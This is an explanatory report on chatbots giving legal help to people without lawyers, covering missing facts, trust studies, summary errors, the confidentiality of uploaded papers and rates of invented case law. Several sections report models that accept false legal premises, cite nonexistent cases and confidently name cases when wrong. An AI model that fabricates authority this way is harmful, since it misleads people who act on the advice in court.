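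The message has all three defects. It omits the state, the date the papers arrived and any mention of a court. It uses the lay term "letter" for a document with legal force. The tenant also assumes that broken heating entitles them to stop paying rent, but in many states that is true only if they have first taken certain steps, such as giving written notice.

A chatbot that takes the message at face value might reply that a landlord cannot evict anyone without going to court, that the tenant should answer the letter in writing and keep a copy, and that a meeting could be a good time to negotiate. This is reasonable advice about a letter, but a tenant who follows it may treat the 14th as an optional meeting and stay at home. The judge can then enter a default judgment, a ruling against a party who did not respond or appear, and the tenant can lose the home without anyone considering the heating.

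An exam-style version of the same case would read: "A landlord has sued a tenant for unpaid rent and served a summons. What defences might the lack of heating provide?" A strong model would probably answer that well. In the real conversation, it would help most by asking whether the paper has a court's name or a case number on it.

### How much of the argument has evidence behind it

There is good evidence that people without legal training leave out facts that matter. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal models on Chinese civil cases, reports an experiment with 16 undergraduates, half of them law students. Each student read the facts of a real case for two minutes and then, from memory, wrote to a legal assistant as if they were the claimant. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered key to the dispute, and the others included 68.1%, although their messages were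 nearly as long. The experiment partly tests memory, and real claimants have lived through the events rather than skimmed a description of them. But they also have more irrelevant detail to choose from, and may be frightened.

Lou and Shin cite a similar experiment with a mock online court, in which lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges who did not know who had written each claim rated the lay drafts lower overall, though some lay drafts did well and some lawyers' drafts did poorly.

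There is also direct evidence that models handle missing legal facts badly. In November 2026 the data company Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released SG-LegalClarify, a test of 19 models on Singapore law. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, gives the example of a driver who asks what the penalty will be for speeding on an expressway. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points, none of which the driver has mentioned.

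Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions for the test and deliberately left facts like these out of 760 of them. The models could ask a simulated user for the missing facts. Without web search, they asked no clarifying question in about 39% of the incomplete scenarios, and on average they asked about only 39% of the facts that experts considered relevant. They also asked needless questions in about 28% of the complete scenarios, so asking more often would not by itself solve the problem.

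SG-LegalClarify pairs each incomplete question with a complete one, which is close to the comparison that Lou and Shin call for. Sehwag does not say in the announcement how far accuracy fell between the two versions, which is the figure Lou and Shin most need to support their argument.

Another of its results suggests that their argument is too generous to the models. In some runs, models with web search asked about every missing fact, as a lawyer would. They still reached the correct conclusion only 55.6% of the time. They were wrong 32.1% of the time and gave no conclusion in the rest, so more than a third of the conclusions they reached were wrong. Similarly, Vals AI found in the immigration test that models that asked more questions did not score higher overall. Having all the facts would help the tenant with the summons, but it would not guarantee a correct answer.

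Lou and Shin also say that every legal benchmark they know of uses facts already tidied by lawyers, but at least one earlier test, *PLawBench* (January 2026), includes consultations in which the user's story is fragmented, emotional and missing decisive details. Models earn credit for spotting contradictions and asking for the fact that would decide the case. They lose points if they dwell on the user's feelings or possible retaliation by the other side and never address the contract or payment records.

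Lou and Shin's own experiment is much weaker evidence. They gave three small, older OpenAI models 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, which draws on law school exams. In one version they put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word. In another they surrounded the question with sentences about beautiful scenery, or scattered such sentences through it. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. Lou and Shin rightly call this far from definitive. Few people mistype every second word, and current models may well cope better.

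They predict that better models could widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without. The prediction rests on a 2025 finding, from outside law, that training models to reason made them on average 24% worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions. If that still holds, each new model would help a lawyer, who supplies complete facts, more than a tenant, who does not. The mechanism is plausible, but the prediction is still conjecture because nobody has tracked the gap in legal questions from one generation of models to the next.

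### Whose advice people would act on

An incomplete or mistaken answer does less harm if the reader doubts it. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested how people in the UK react to legal advice from a chatbot and from lawyers. They wrote 18 short problems in traffic, planning and property law, based on questions from a Reddit legal forum, and got answers from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and three specialist lawyers. Participants read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

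| Experiment | Participants | Told who wrote it? | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2 (repeat) | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who did not know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on a lawyer's, and the researchers found the same when they repeated the experiment with new participants. The difference was small, about half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. Among people who knew the source, the difference was not statistically significant. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer.

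In a third experiment, 110 other people judged who had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would correctly pick out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That is little protection for someone deciding whether to trust unlabelled advice.

The researchers did not check whether any of the advice was correct, so the experiments cannot show that people prefer worse advice. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average, compared with 170) and harder to read by a standard measure, and readers may have taken the difficult language as a sign of expertise. The lawyers were unpaid and wrote one-paragraph summaries, which is not how lawyers usually give advice.

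In one of the 18 problems, ChatGPT accepted a mistaken premise. The user wrote that their father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law", which is not the name of any UK statute. ChatGPT repeated the name as if the law existed and said the section forbids obstructing the road. The lawyer's answer looks no more authoritative to a lay reader, but the lawyer inferred that the ticket must refer to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which deals with breaking a traffic order and carries a fine of up to £1,000. The lawyer also noted that the user had never said the father was driving a car.

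### Whether people check

People can easily say they would act on legal advice when the problem is someone else's. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 153 Reddit posts, from January 2023 to January 2026, in which people described using AI for their own legal matters. In about 17% of the posts, the writer reported checking the advice independently, for example against a legal source, with a professional or with another model. In 30 of the 153 discussions, the writer asked other Reddit users about the advice while there was still time to change course. Most posts mentioned neither kind of check.

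Many people in the Reddit posts describe acting on AI advice without mentioning any check. Some may have checked without saying so, and people who post about AI on Reddit are hardly typical of tenants or debtors. Owens and colleagues also conclude that the practical effect of such advice depends on how credible it looks, not on how accurate it is. Their data cannot establish this, because they did not measure accuracy.

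The checks people did describe varied in value. Fifteen posts described putting the same question to several models, in one instance making them "argue with each other". This can expose a made-up court case, but models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. How well asking Reddit works depends on the forum. In the legal forums, two-thirds of replies addressed the substance of the problem, but posts drew only 2.5 replies on average. Posts in forums about AI products drew an average of 38.4 replies, but only about one in nine addressed the substance, and supportive replies outnumbered sceptical ones.

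People reported good results most often when the other side had no lawyer either, and least often when it had one. These outcomes are self-reported, and AI may have had little to do with them. But the pattern is discouraging for tenants facing eviction, who rarely have a lawyer, while landlords often do. In 2013, 98% of New York tenants in eviction proceedings had no lawyer, according to a figure Lou and Shin cite.

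One Reddit user facing eviction said ChatGPT had wrongly counted their caregiver grants as income, an error that could matter a great deal to someone whose eligibility for help depends on income. But it also stored a reminder to contact a law firm that takes cases for free and repeated it in every later session, which a busy legal aid office would struggle to do.

### Trials in legal aid

The best way to find out whether a chatbot is a good first place to ask would be to compare how cases ended for people who used one and people who did not. Legal aid groups have tried many AI tools, but published comparisons of this kind are hard to find.

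Much of the work is still at the prototype stage. Between January and June 2026, student teams at Stanford built tools with legal organisations, including one to help run a housing hotline and one to spot defects in a three-day eviction warning. Stanford Law School (2026) reports that the teams made significant progress but that none of the tools was ready for wide release by that summer.

Margaret Hagan, who works on such projects there, writes in *Why Legal Help AI R+D Gets Stuck* that prototypes often work well in a controlled demonstration but fail with real users. A tool built for one organisation also often needs rebuilding before another can use it. This is one practitioner's experience, not a measurement, but it is what we would expect if Lou and Shin are right.

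A proper trial could be simple. A court could offer a chatbot to tenants with eviction cases in some weeks and not others, then use its own records to compare how many attended their hearings and how many lost by default. Those figures would be more informative about the tenant with the "letter" than another rubric score.

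## Summarising leases, contracts and court papers: accuracy and confidentiality

The tenant who described a summons as a "letter" would have done better to upload it. A chatbot that has the document doesn't depend on the tenant to notice the court's name or the case number. It also has the exact wording, so it relies less on its training text. But a summary can leave out the one clause that matters to the reader, and uploading the document gives a company a copy that an opponent or the police may try to obtain.

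### How a summary goes wrong

When a chatbot answers from memory, the most serious risk is false information, such as a rule from the wrong state or a court case that does not exist. A summary of a supplied document can contain false information too, but the greater risk is that it omits a clause that matters to the reader, because every summary leaves things out and the chatbot usually lacks the information to tell which clauses apply to them.

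Summarising errors are a serious problem in legal documents because a few words can change the meaning of a whole sentence. If a lease lets the tenant leave early provided that they give 60 days' written notice, a summary that says "you can leave early" drops the condition. A summary can also turn a duty into advice, so that "the tenant shall insure the contents" becomes "it's a good idea to get insurance". A model may attach a date to the wrong event, or swap the parties and make the tenant responsible for repairs that the landlord owes. Readers who use a summary to avoid reading the original can't find these errors without comparing the two.

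Parts of a document can be lost or garbled before they reach the model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so with a very long file the software may pass on only the passages that look relevant to the request. It may leave out an exception in a schedule forty pages after the rule. Software also has to convert a scan into text, and it can garble a faint stamp or a handwritten date. Users can leave out text themselves, for example by photographing only the front of a two-sided notice. The resulting summary may still read as smoothly as one based on the full document.

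### A refusal notice with an exception

Suppose someone whose work permit ran out in February receives a notice, dated 2 March, refusing to renew it. The invented notice includes this paragraph:

> You may appeal. Your appeal must reach this office within 30 days of the date of this notice, or within 14 days if your permit has already expired. Enclose the fee of $675. We will return any appeal that arrives without the fee, and returning it does not extend the deadline.

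A person uploads a document and asks a chatbot what it means. The chatbot replies: "The office refused your renewal, but you can appeal. You have 30 days from 2 March, and the fee is $675. Send the appeal early so that it arrives in time."

This summary gives the wrong deadline for this person, whose permit has expired and who therefore has until 16 March, not 1 April. It is clear and friendly, every figure in it comes from the notice, and it would be right for most people who get such a notice. If this person's appeal arrives on 20 March with the full fee, it is four days late, though the sender thinks it is twelve days early. The office can refuse to consider it, and the person may lose the chance to get the permit back without starting again.

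The summary also omits what happens to an appeal sent without the fee. Someone short of money might post the appeal first and plan to pay later, and that appeal would fail too.

A narrower request would probably have worked better: "My permit expired in February. Which deadline applies to me? Quote the sentence." The reader could then find that sentence on the page. But asking which deadline applies to a particular person moves the chatbot from legal information to legal advice. A summary that listed both deadlines would have been only legal information and would still have saved the appeal.

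### Why word-overlap scores miss legal errors

A faithful summary states nothing that the document does not support. A useful legal summary must also keep whatever could change what the reader should do. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tests of legal AI, lists the usual ways of scoring generated text: the automatic measures ROUGE-L and BERTScore, human assessors, and another language model acting as judge.

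ROUGE-L compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person. It finds the longest series of words that appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words and the two summaries have *m* and *n* words, the usual score is 2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

The 15-word reference for the invented notice is "You must appeal within 30 days, or within 14 days if your permit has expired." Three possible summaries score as follows.

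| Summary | Accurate? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| You must appeal within 14 days, or within 30 days if your permit has expired. | No, the deadlines are swapped | 87% |
| You must appeal within 30 days. | No, the exception is missing | 57% |
| If your permit has already run out, you get 14 days to appeal; otherwise you get 30. | Yes | 25% |

The only accurate summary ranks last because its words and their order differ from the reference, while the summary that would mislead every reader ranks first. BERTScore matches words by a numerical representation of their meaning, so it scores paraphrases more fairly. It would still probably give a high score to the summary with the swapped deadlines, because that summary contains exactly the same words as the reference.

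Checking the summary against the document in both directions works better. An assessor first looks in the document for support for each statement in the summary, which catches invented or swapped details. The assessor then looks in the summary for each of the document's conditions, exceptions, deadlines and parties, which catches omissions. But a percentage score from a checklist still has the same weakness as in the immigration test, because leaving out the 14-day deadline can lower the score as little as leaving out the office's opening hours.

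Experts have to write such checklists, which Hu and colleagues say makes the checklists hard to use on large collections. Two of the test collections in their survey that include summarising, one Korean and one Swiss, instead score summaries partly by word overlap. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a summary would give a tenant every exception in a lease.

### Two trials against human summarisers

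In 2024 Amazon Web Services ran a trial for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator. Amazon chose Meta's Llama2-70B as the most promising of several models and used it to summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The model was prompted to include mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers and context, according to a press account quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Futurism reports that in blind assessments the AI summaries scored 47% on the trial's rubric and the human ones 81%.

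Futurism treated this as a sign that AI may have little practical use in most workplaces, but five documents and one model are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Llama 2 could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, so the software probably had to feed it longer submissions in pieces. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports that ASIC expected later models to do better. The design still has one strength, which is that it tested whether a summary contained what a particular reader needed. A tenant or a visa applicant would judge a summary the same way.

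A year later, the Vals Legal AI Report (February 2025) reached the opposite result. It compared legal AI products with a control group of lawyers on seven tasks drawn from large US law firms, including summarising documents, answering questions about them and building chronologies. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark* (2025) lists four vendors, Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow. The best summariser was Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, which runs on several models, including OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Vals AI's *CoCounsel* (2025) gives the product's results beside the lawyers'.

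| Task | CoCounsel | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | 77.2% | 50.3% |
| Answering questions about documents | 89.6% | 70.1% |
| Building a chronology | 78.0% | 80.2% |

The 27-point lead in summarising is far outside the margins of error of three to four points on each side. But 50.3% is a strangely low score for lawyers doing routine work. They may have deliberately written short summaries for a colleague who would know what to ask next, and lost marks for every point they left out as unimportant. A fifth vendor, LexisNexis, withdrew from every task except legal research after Vals AI had written the report. If vendors can withdraw that late, the published scores may make the remaining products look better than they are.

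The two trials' scores can't be compared directly because each trial used its own documents and rubric. Both predate today's general assistants, and neither included a lease, an eviction notice or a reader without legal training. It would be surprising if a current model did as badly as Llama 2, but an average score does not measure how often a model leaves an exception out of a summary.

CoCounsel and the lawyers both did better at answering questions about a document than at summarising one. This is some support for asking narrow questions, though the summarising rubric may just have been harsher. Asking a question also lets readers tell the model what they care about.

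### What happens to the uploaded papers

An uploaded document goes to the company that runs the chatbot. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. In August 2026 the Washington Post reported that a growing number of Americans had had their chats made public in court. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes the Post describing chatbots as custodians of intimate data that police, companies and opponents in lawsuits can seek.

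US law has two main protections that might keep such material from an opponent. Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that are made to get or give legal advice and kept confidential. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared because of a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. In federal civil cases, it comes from Rule 26(b)(3), which protects documents prepared in anticipation of litigation "by or for another party or its representative". Work-product protection is easier to overcome than privilege, because an opponent can sometimes obtain the material by showing a substantial need for it and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent.

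Two federal judges applied these rules to chatbots on the same day, 10 February 2026, and came out on opposite sides.

### *United States v. Heppner*

Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude in 2025 to write reports on possible defence strategy. He already had lawyers and knew that prosecutors were investigating, but his lawyers had not suggested using Claude. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording the chats. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) allowed the prosecutors to read them.

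For Judge Rakoff, the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat attorney-client privilege. He also found that the chats were not confidential, because Heppner had agreed to a privacy policy under which Anthropic collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, trained on them, and could share them with third parties, including government regulators. Finally, he found that Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice, because no lawyer had directed him to use it and Claude disclaims giving such advice.

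Rakoff admitted that purpose was a closer question, and his reasoning on it is the least convincing part of the opinion. The evidence for the disclaimer was Claude's reply when the government asked whether it could give legal advice. That reply doesn't show what Claude told Heppner, and the audit by Escher and colleagues found that chatbots often give advice once a user describes a real case.

Heppner later shared the documents with the defence lawyers, but a client cannot make an unprivileged document privileged by giving it to a lawyer. According to a footnote, if Heppner typed in privileged information from the lawyers, Heppner gave up the privilege in it. The same risk applies to anyone who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to get it in plain English, or who uploads a lawyer's letters, as Dela Torre did in the events behind *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*.

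Rakoff rejected the work-product claim because, in his view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents and conceded that they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

Rakoff left open the possibility that Claude would have counted as the lawyers' agent, as an outside expert sometimes does, if they had told Heppner to use it. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* calls the holding unremarkable and treats this passage as the notable part. The possibility does not help people who use a chatbot because they have no lawyer.

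### *Warner v. Gilbarco* and later rulings

Sohyon Warner used ChatGPT while suing a former employer in Michigan without a lawyer. The defendants demanded all documents and information about Warner's use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, refused the demand and told them their preoccupation with the subject "needs to abate".

The demand came 18 days after the deadline for discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant material, and Patti rejected it for that reason alone. Patti also held that, even if the demand had been on time, the information had little or no relevance and the work-product rule protected it. The rule covers a party's own preparation, even if the party has no lawyer. Warner did not give up the protection by typing into ChatGPT, because a litigant loses it only by disclosing material to an opponent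 or in a way likely to reach one. Patti wrote that chatbots are "tools, not persons". The reasoning about ChatGPT was not strictly needed, because the demand was late anyway, and the order does not bind other courts.

Other judges have still adopted it. In Colorado, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, protected a self-represented litigant's AI-assisted preparation in an employment case. She reasoned that email providers collect users' data, as chatbot companies do, yet having a Gmail account does not end all expectation of privacy. She added that self-represented litigants have to meet the same standards as everyone else and should get the same protection.

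In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a New York business dispute, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI, rather than the litigant John Recchio, for his prompts and uploads and ChatGPT's replies. Justice Rhonda Fischer cancelled the subpoena, finding the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive. She also complained that Recchio's use of AI was frustrating the litigation and warned of sanctions if he broke the court's new rules on AI.

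A Texas decision of June 2026, *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, extended the protection to a company that had lawyers. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, describe *Heppner* as the lone outlier and say all four civil decisions distinguish it. That overstates the agreement, because Patti's order does not mention *Heppner* and came a week before Rakoff's written opinion.

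Lawyers disagree about what separates the cases. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* distinguishes people who represent themselves from people who have lawyers but consult a chatbot on their own initiative. This distinction fits *Heppner*, *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini* but not *Tate*, where the party had lawyers and still won. The wording of the rules explains *Tate* better, because the Texas rule, like the federal civil one, protects material prepared by or for a party.

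Dominguez Braswell relied partly on that wording to distinguish *Heppner* as a criminal case. But Rakoff also expressly disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier New York civil decision that had protected a party's own material without requiring a lawyer's direction. So he might well rule against a civil litigant too. Until an appeals court settles the point, the answer may depend on the judge.

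These rulings protect preparation for a lawsuit, so they probably don't protect someone who uploads a lease before signing it, when no dispute is expected. None of them treats a chatbot like a lawyer.

### The other side's confidential papers

Litigants also upload documents that their opponents have handed over. Courts often issue protective orders, which limit what each side may do with the other's confidential papers, and several judges have now applied these orders to AI. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell barred confidential material from standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar tools. She also made the plaintiff name the tool already used, because the name alone would not reveal any strategy. Smith (2026) reports that the court in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* barred "open-loop" tools for all discovery material and required closed, secure ones. The report, *Jeffries v.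 Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, appears on the blog of Everlaw, which sells AI tools to lawyers.

These limits are harder on people without lawyers. The plaintiff in *Morgan* complained of an unfair disadvantage because the company's law firm kept its own AI system. A firm can pay for a service whose provider promises not to train on the firm's files, but a person using the free version of a chatbot usually can't get those terms.

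A ruling of 2 December 2026 shows how easily someone can break such an order without uploading anything in the ordinary sense. Alan Tillman, defending a trademark suit by Airbnb without a lawyer, kept the company's confidential files in a folder on a home computer and let OpenAI's Codex, a program that can open files by itself, work there. The protective order required anyone who intended to "submit" such files to an AI tool to certify certain safeguards in writing first. Tillman argued that nothing had been uploaded, but the judge held that giving the program access was submission (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*).

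The court barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay the company's reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion, but it refused to ban AI from the whole case. Tillman had also told Airbnb that he could not independently certify how the provider's retention and backup systems worked. This is a fair point that applies to anyone who promises a court that a chatbot has deleted something.

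### Whether chats should have a privilege of their own

Some advocates want the law to go further and protect conversations with chatbots as such. The justice gap illustrates their case most clearly. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may admit to ChatGPT that they missed rent and hear it read out in court, while one who can afford a lawyer can admit it in private. Dominguez Braswell was ruling only on work product, but she reasoned that chatbots invite people to confide, simulate empathy, and often leave them unaware of what happens to what they share, which also helps the advocates' case.

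The law professor Ira Robbins argues against an AI privilege in an essay that Rakoff quotes. Recognised privileges rest on a trusting relationship between people, such as a client and a licensed professional who owes duties and can face discipline. A chatbot holds no licence that could be taken away. Judges read existing privileges narrowly because every privilege keeps relevant evidence from the court. A broad AI privilege could have kept Heppner's reports from the prosecutors. The law also does not protect what a tenant tells a friend in confidence or types into a search engine.

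The dispute is partly about whether a chatbot is a tool, like a word processor. If it is, typing into it discloses nothing to anyone. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that represented Heppner, argues for treating AI this way within existing privilege law, which would have helped its client. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the *Heppner* decision on the ground that a chatbot answers back, so using one is closer to talking to an outsider. But this feature can support either side, because it is also why people tell chatbots so much.

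For people already in a civil lawsuit, work-product protection covers much of what an AI privilege would cover, and courts can extend it without new legislation. A privilege would add the most protection for people who have no lawsuit yet and for suspects in criminal cases. However, the loss of evidence would also be most serious in criminal cases.

Even a broad privilege would mainly restrain courts and opponents. It would not by itself stop a chatbot company from training on an uploaded lease or letting contractors read it. Preventing this would require a duty of confidentiality on the company, with penalties for breaking it. Such a duty would also answer part of Robbins's objection.

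## How often models get case law wrong: the Stanford tests and what followed

A chatbot asked to summarise a lease is given the text, but one asked to find court decisions that support a litigant's argument must usually take them from its training text or search for them. Two studies by researchers at Stanford and Yale produced the error rates that people still quote for this task, 58% to 88% for general-purpose models and 17% to 33% for research tools sold to lawyers. The studies tested systems from 2023 and 2024. Newer models invent fewer cases than the oldest of these systems, but they still invent some, and they also cite real sources for claims those sources do not support.

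### Four models and 15,000 federal cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the US federal courts (the district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court) and wrote 14 types of question about them. The easy questions asked for facts from the first page of a decision, such as which judge wrote it. Harder ones asked for a quotation, or whether the court had affirmed or reversed the ruling below. The hardest asked for things like the central holding, the legal rule that a case stands for. Four models answered from memory: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2.

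For nine of the question types, the researchers compared each answer with court records. They had no answer key for the other five, so they asked each question twice, with the model set to vary its replies, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions. At least one of two contradictory answers must be false, but this check misses mistakes that the model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate. Refusals to answer did not count as hallucinations.

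On the questions with an answer key, the models hallucinated between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. GPT-4 always named the right court for Supreme Court cases, because the citation format identifies it, but it named the wrong district court 83% of the time. When asked whether an appeals court had affirmed or reversed, GPT-4 was wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. The models did best on famous Supreme Court cases and worst on ordinary trial-court decisions.

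Dahl and colleagues also asked the models about dissents by judges who had not dissented. GPT-4 answered as if the dissent were real for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases. Llama 2 almost never did, but often because its answers wrongly stated that the case or judge did not exist.

To measure confidence, the researchers asked each question ten times and counted how often the replies agreed with the model's main answer. A model that gives the same answer eight times out of ten should be right about 80% of the time. All four models were overconfident, by an average of 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. Getting the same answer again was therefore weak evidence that it was correct.

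### Research tools with a legal database

By 2024 legal publishers were selling AI research tools that retrieve documents from their own databases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out.

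The researchers registered 202 questions in advance so that they could not pick ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that varied between courts or had changed, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts. Legally trained readers scored every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without a source counted as incomplete.

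| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The last column makes Ask Practical Law AI look more reliable than it was, because the tool avoided many errors by not answering. Excluding incomplete answers, about 45% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more chances to include something false.

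The study refuted the marketing claims, but it also showed that retrieval helps, since all three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database.

### Why the old figures do not describe today's assistants

Researchers still cite both ranges. *Commit or Abstain?*, published in October 2026, quotes the 17% to 33% range and the 58% figure beside newer results. But developers have since replaced the models that Dahl and colleagues tested, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool while Magesh and colleagues were finishing their paper.

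The questions were also unlike the ones most people ask. In the WildChat logs, people mostly asked about their own rights and options. Dahl and colleagues sampled cases from more than two centuries, many of them obscure, and asked things that few users want to know, such as who wrote the opinion. Their study covered only federal courts, not the state courts that hear most everyday disputes. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and say their rate is not an estimate for legal questions in general.

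The wording of a request can also greatly change the result. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a quotation from an appeals court decision, it gave a false one 0.1% of the time. When they included three sample questions with answers, the rate rose to 64%. The likely explanation is that GPT-4 declined the request without examples, which did not count as an error, and that the examples prompted it to produce something. A single hallucination rate for GPT-4 on legal questions was therefore not very meaningful, even in 2024.

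### Recognising the law and stating it

Current models do well on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Hu and colleagues count about 91,000 samples in it, drawn from 36 sets of legal texts. On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. But Magesh and colleagues point out that most LegalBench tasks supply the text to analyse. A high score therefore shows that a model can read a contract clause and reason about it, but not that it can remember what a court decided.

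LegalBench also no longer separates strong models from weak ones very well. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored only about four points below Fable 5.1 on LegalBench, but almost 20 points below it on the immigration test.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 1,042 questions, comparing how well they recognise a right answer with how well they write one. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. On the 737 questions that required a written answer, GPT-5.4 had the best average score, 0.451 out of 1.

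The score of 0.451 measures how closely an answer matches an expert's reference answer, so it doesn't mean "right 45% of the time". Three-quarters of the score comes from the formula 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the answer's statements that the reference supports and *R* is the share of the reference's statements that the answer includes. If the reference contains one fact, the number of an article, then an answer that gives the right article and adds three true details has *P* = 1/4 and *R* = 1. It gets 0.4 on this part despite containing no error.

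Human marking gives a better idea of the quality. A legal expert and two students, who did not know which model had written which answer, judged 41.8% of a sample of written answers useful to a practising lawyer. The automated judge had approved only 8.8% of the same sample. The human figure covers all 15 models, including some weak and old ones, so the best would presumably do better. Even so, 41.8% is well below what the multiple-choice results might suggest.

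People checking a chatbot's answer themselves can't rely on how directly it addresses the question, which had almost no relation to whether the answer was correct (a correlation of 0.08). The models also tended to make the same mistakes. When several got a multiple-choice question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option, and a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model. So the Reddit users who put one legal question to several chatbots got weaker confirmation than they probably thought.

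Models' written answers can impress lawyers too. Manrique and colleagues describe a study by Salinas and colleagues in which sixteen US law professors rated short answers from models and from their peers without knowing which were which, and preferred the models' answers. This is good evidence that the Stanford figures are a poor guide to how well current models explain and reason. It is weaker evidence about citations, because a professor can judge reasoning by reading it but has to look up a source to know whether it supports the claim.

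### Invented citations in newer models

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) provides the best recent count of invented cases. The researchers gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models for free ChatGPT users and looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page number to another.

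The error rate was around 25% for GPT-3.5, fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. A shift towards more obscure cases, which are harder to recall, would not by itself explain the rise, because GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest error rate.

These rates leave out misgrounded citations, so the full error rate must be higher. But the requests imitated documents in which courts had found invented cases, and ordinary requests may produce fewer errors. GPT-5.1 is also a year old. The most helpful test for users would have the same current assistants draft the same documents with web search on and off, but a published test of this kind is hard to find.

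*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models, mostly small or older ones, without search. Each question described the legal problem in a real US court decision and asked for the cases the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100, though some of the answers marked wrong may have been real, relevant cases that the court did not cite. More worryingly, when they did badly, 20 of the 21 models still named a specific case more than 94% of the time. Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced the confident inventions but did not help them find the right cases.

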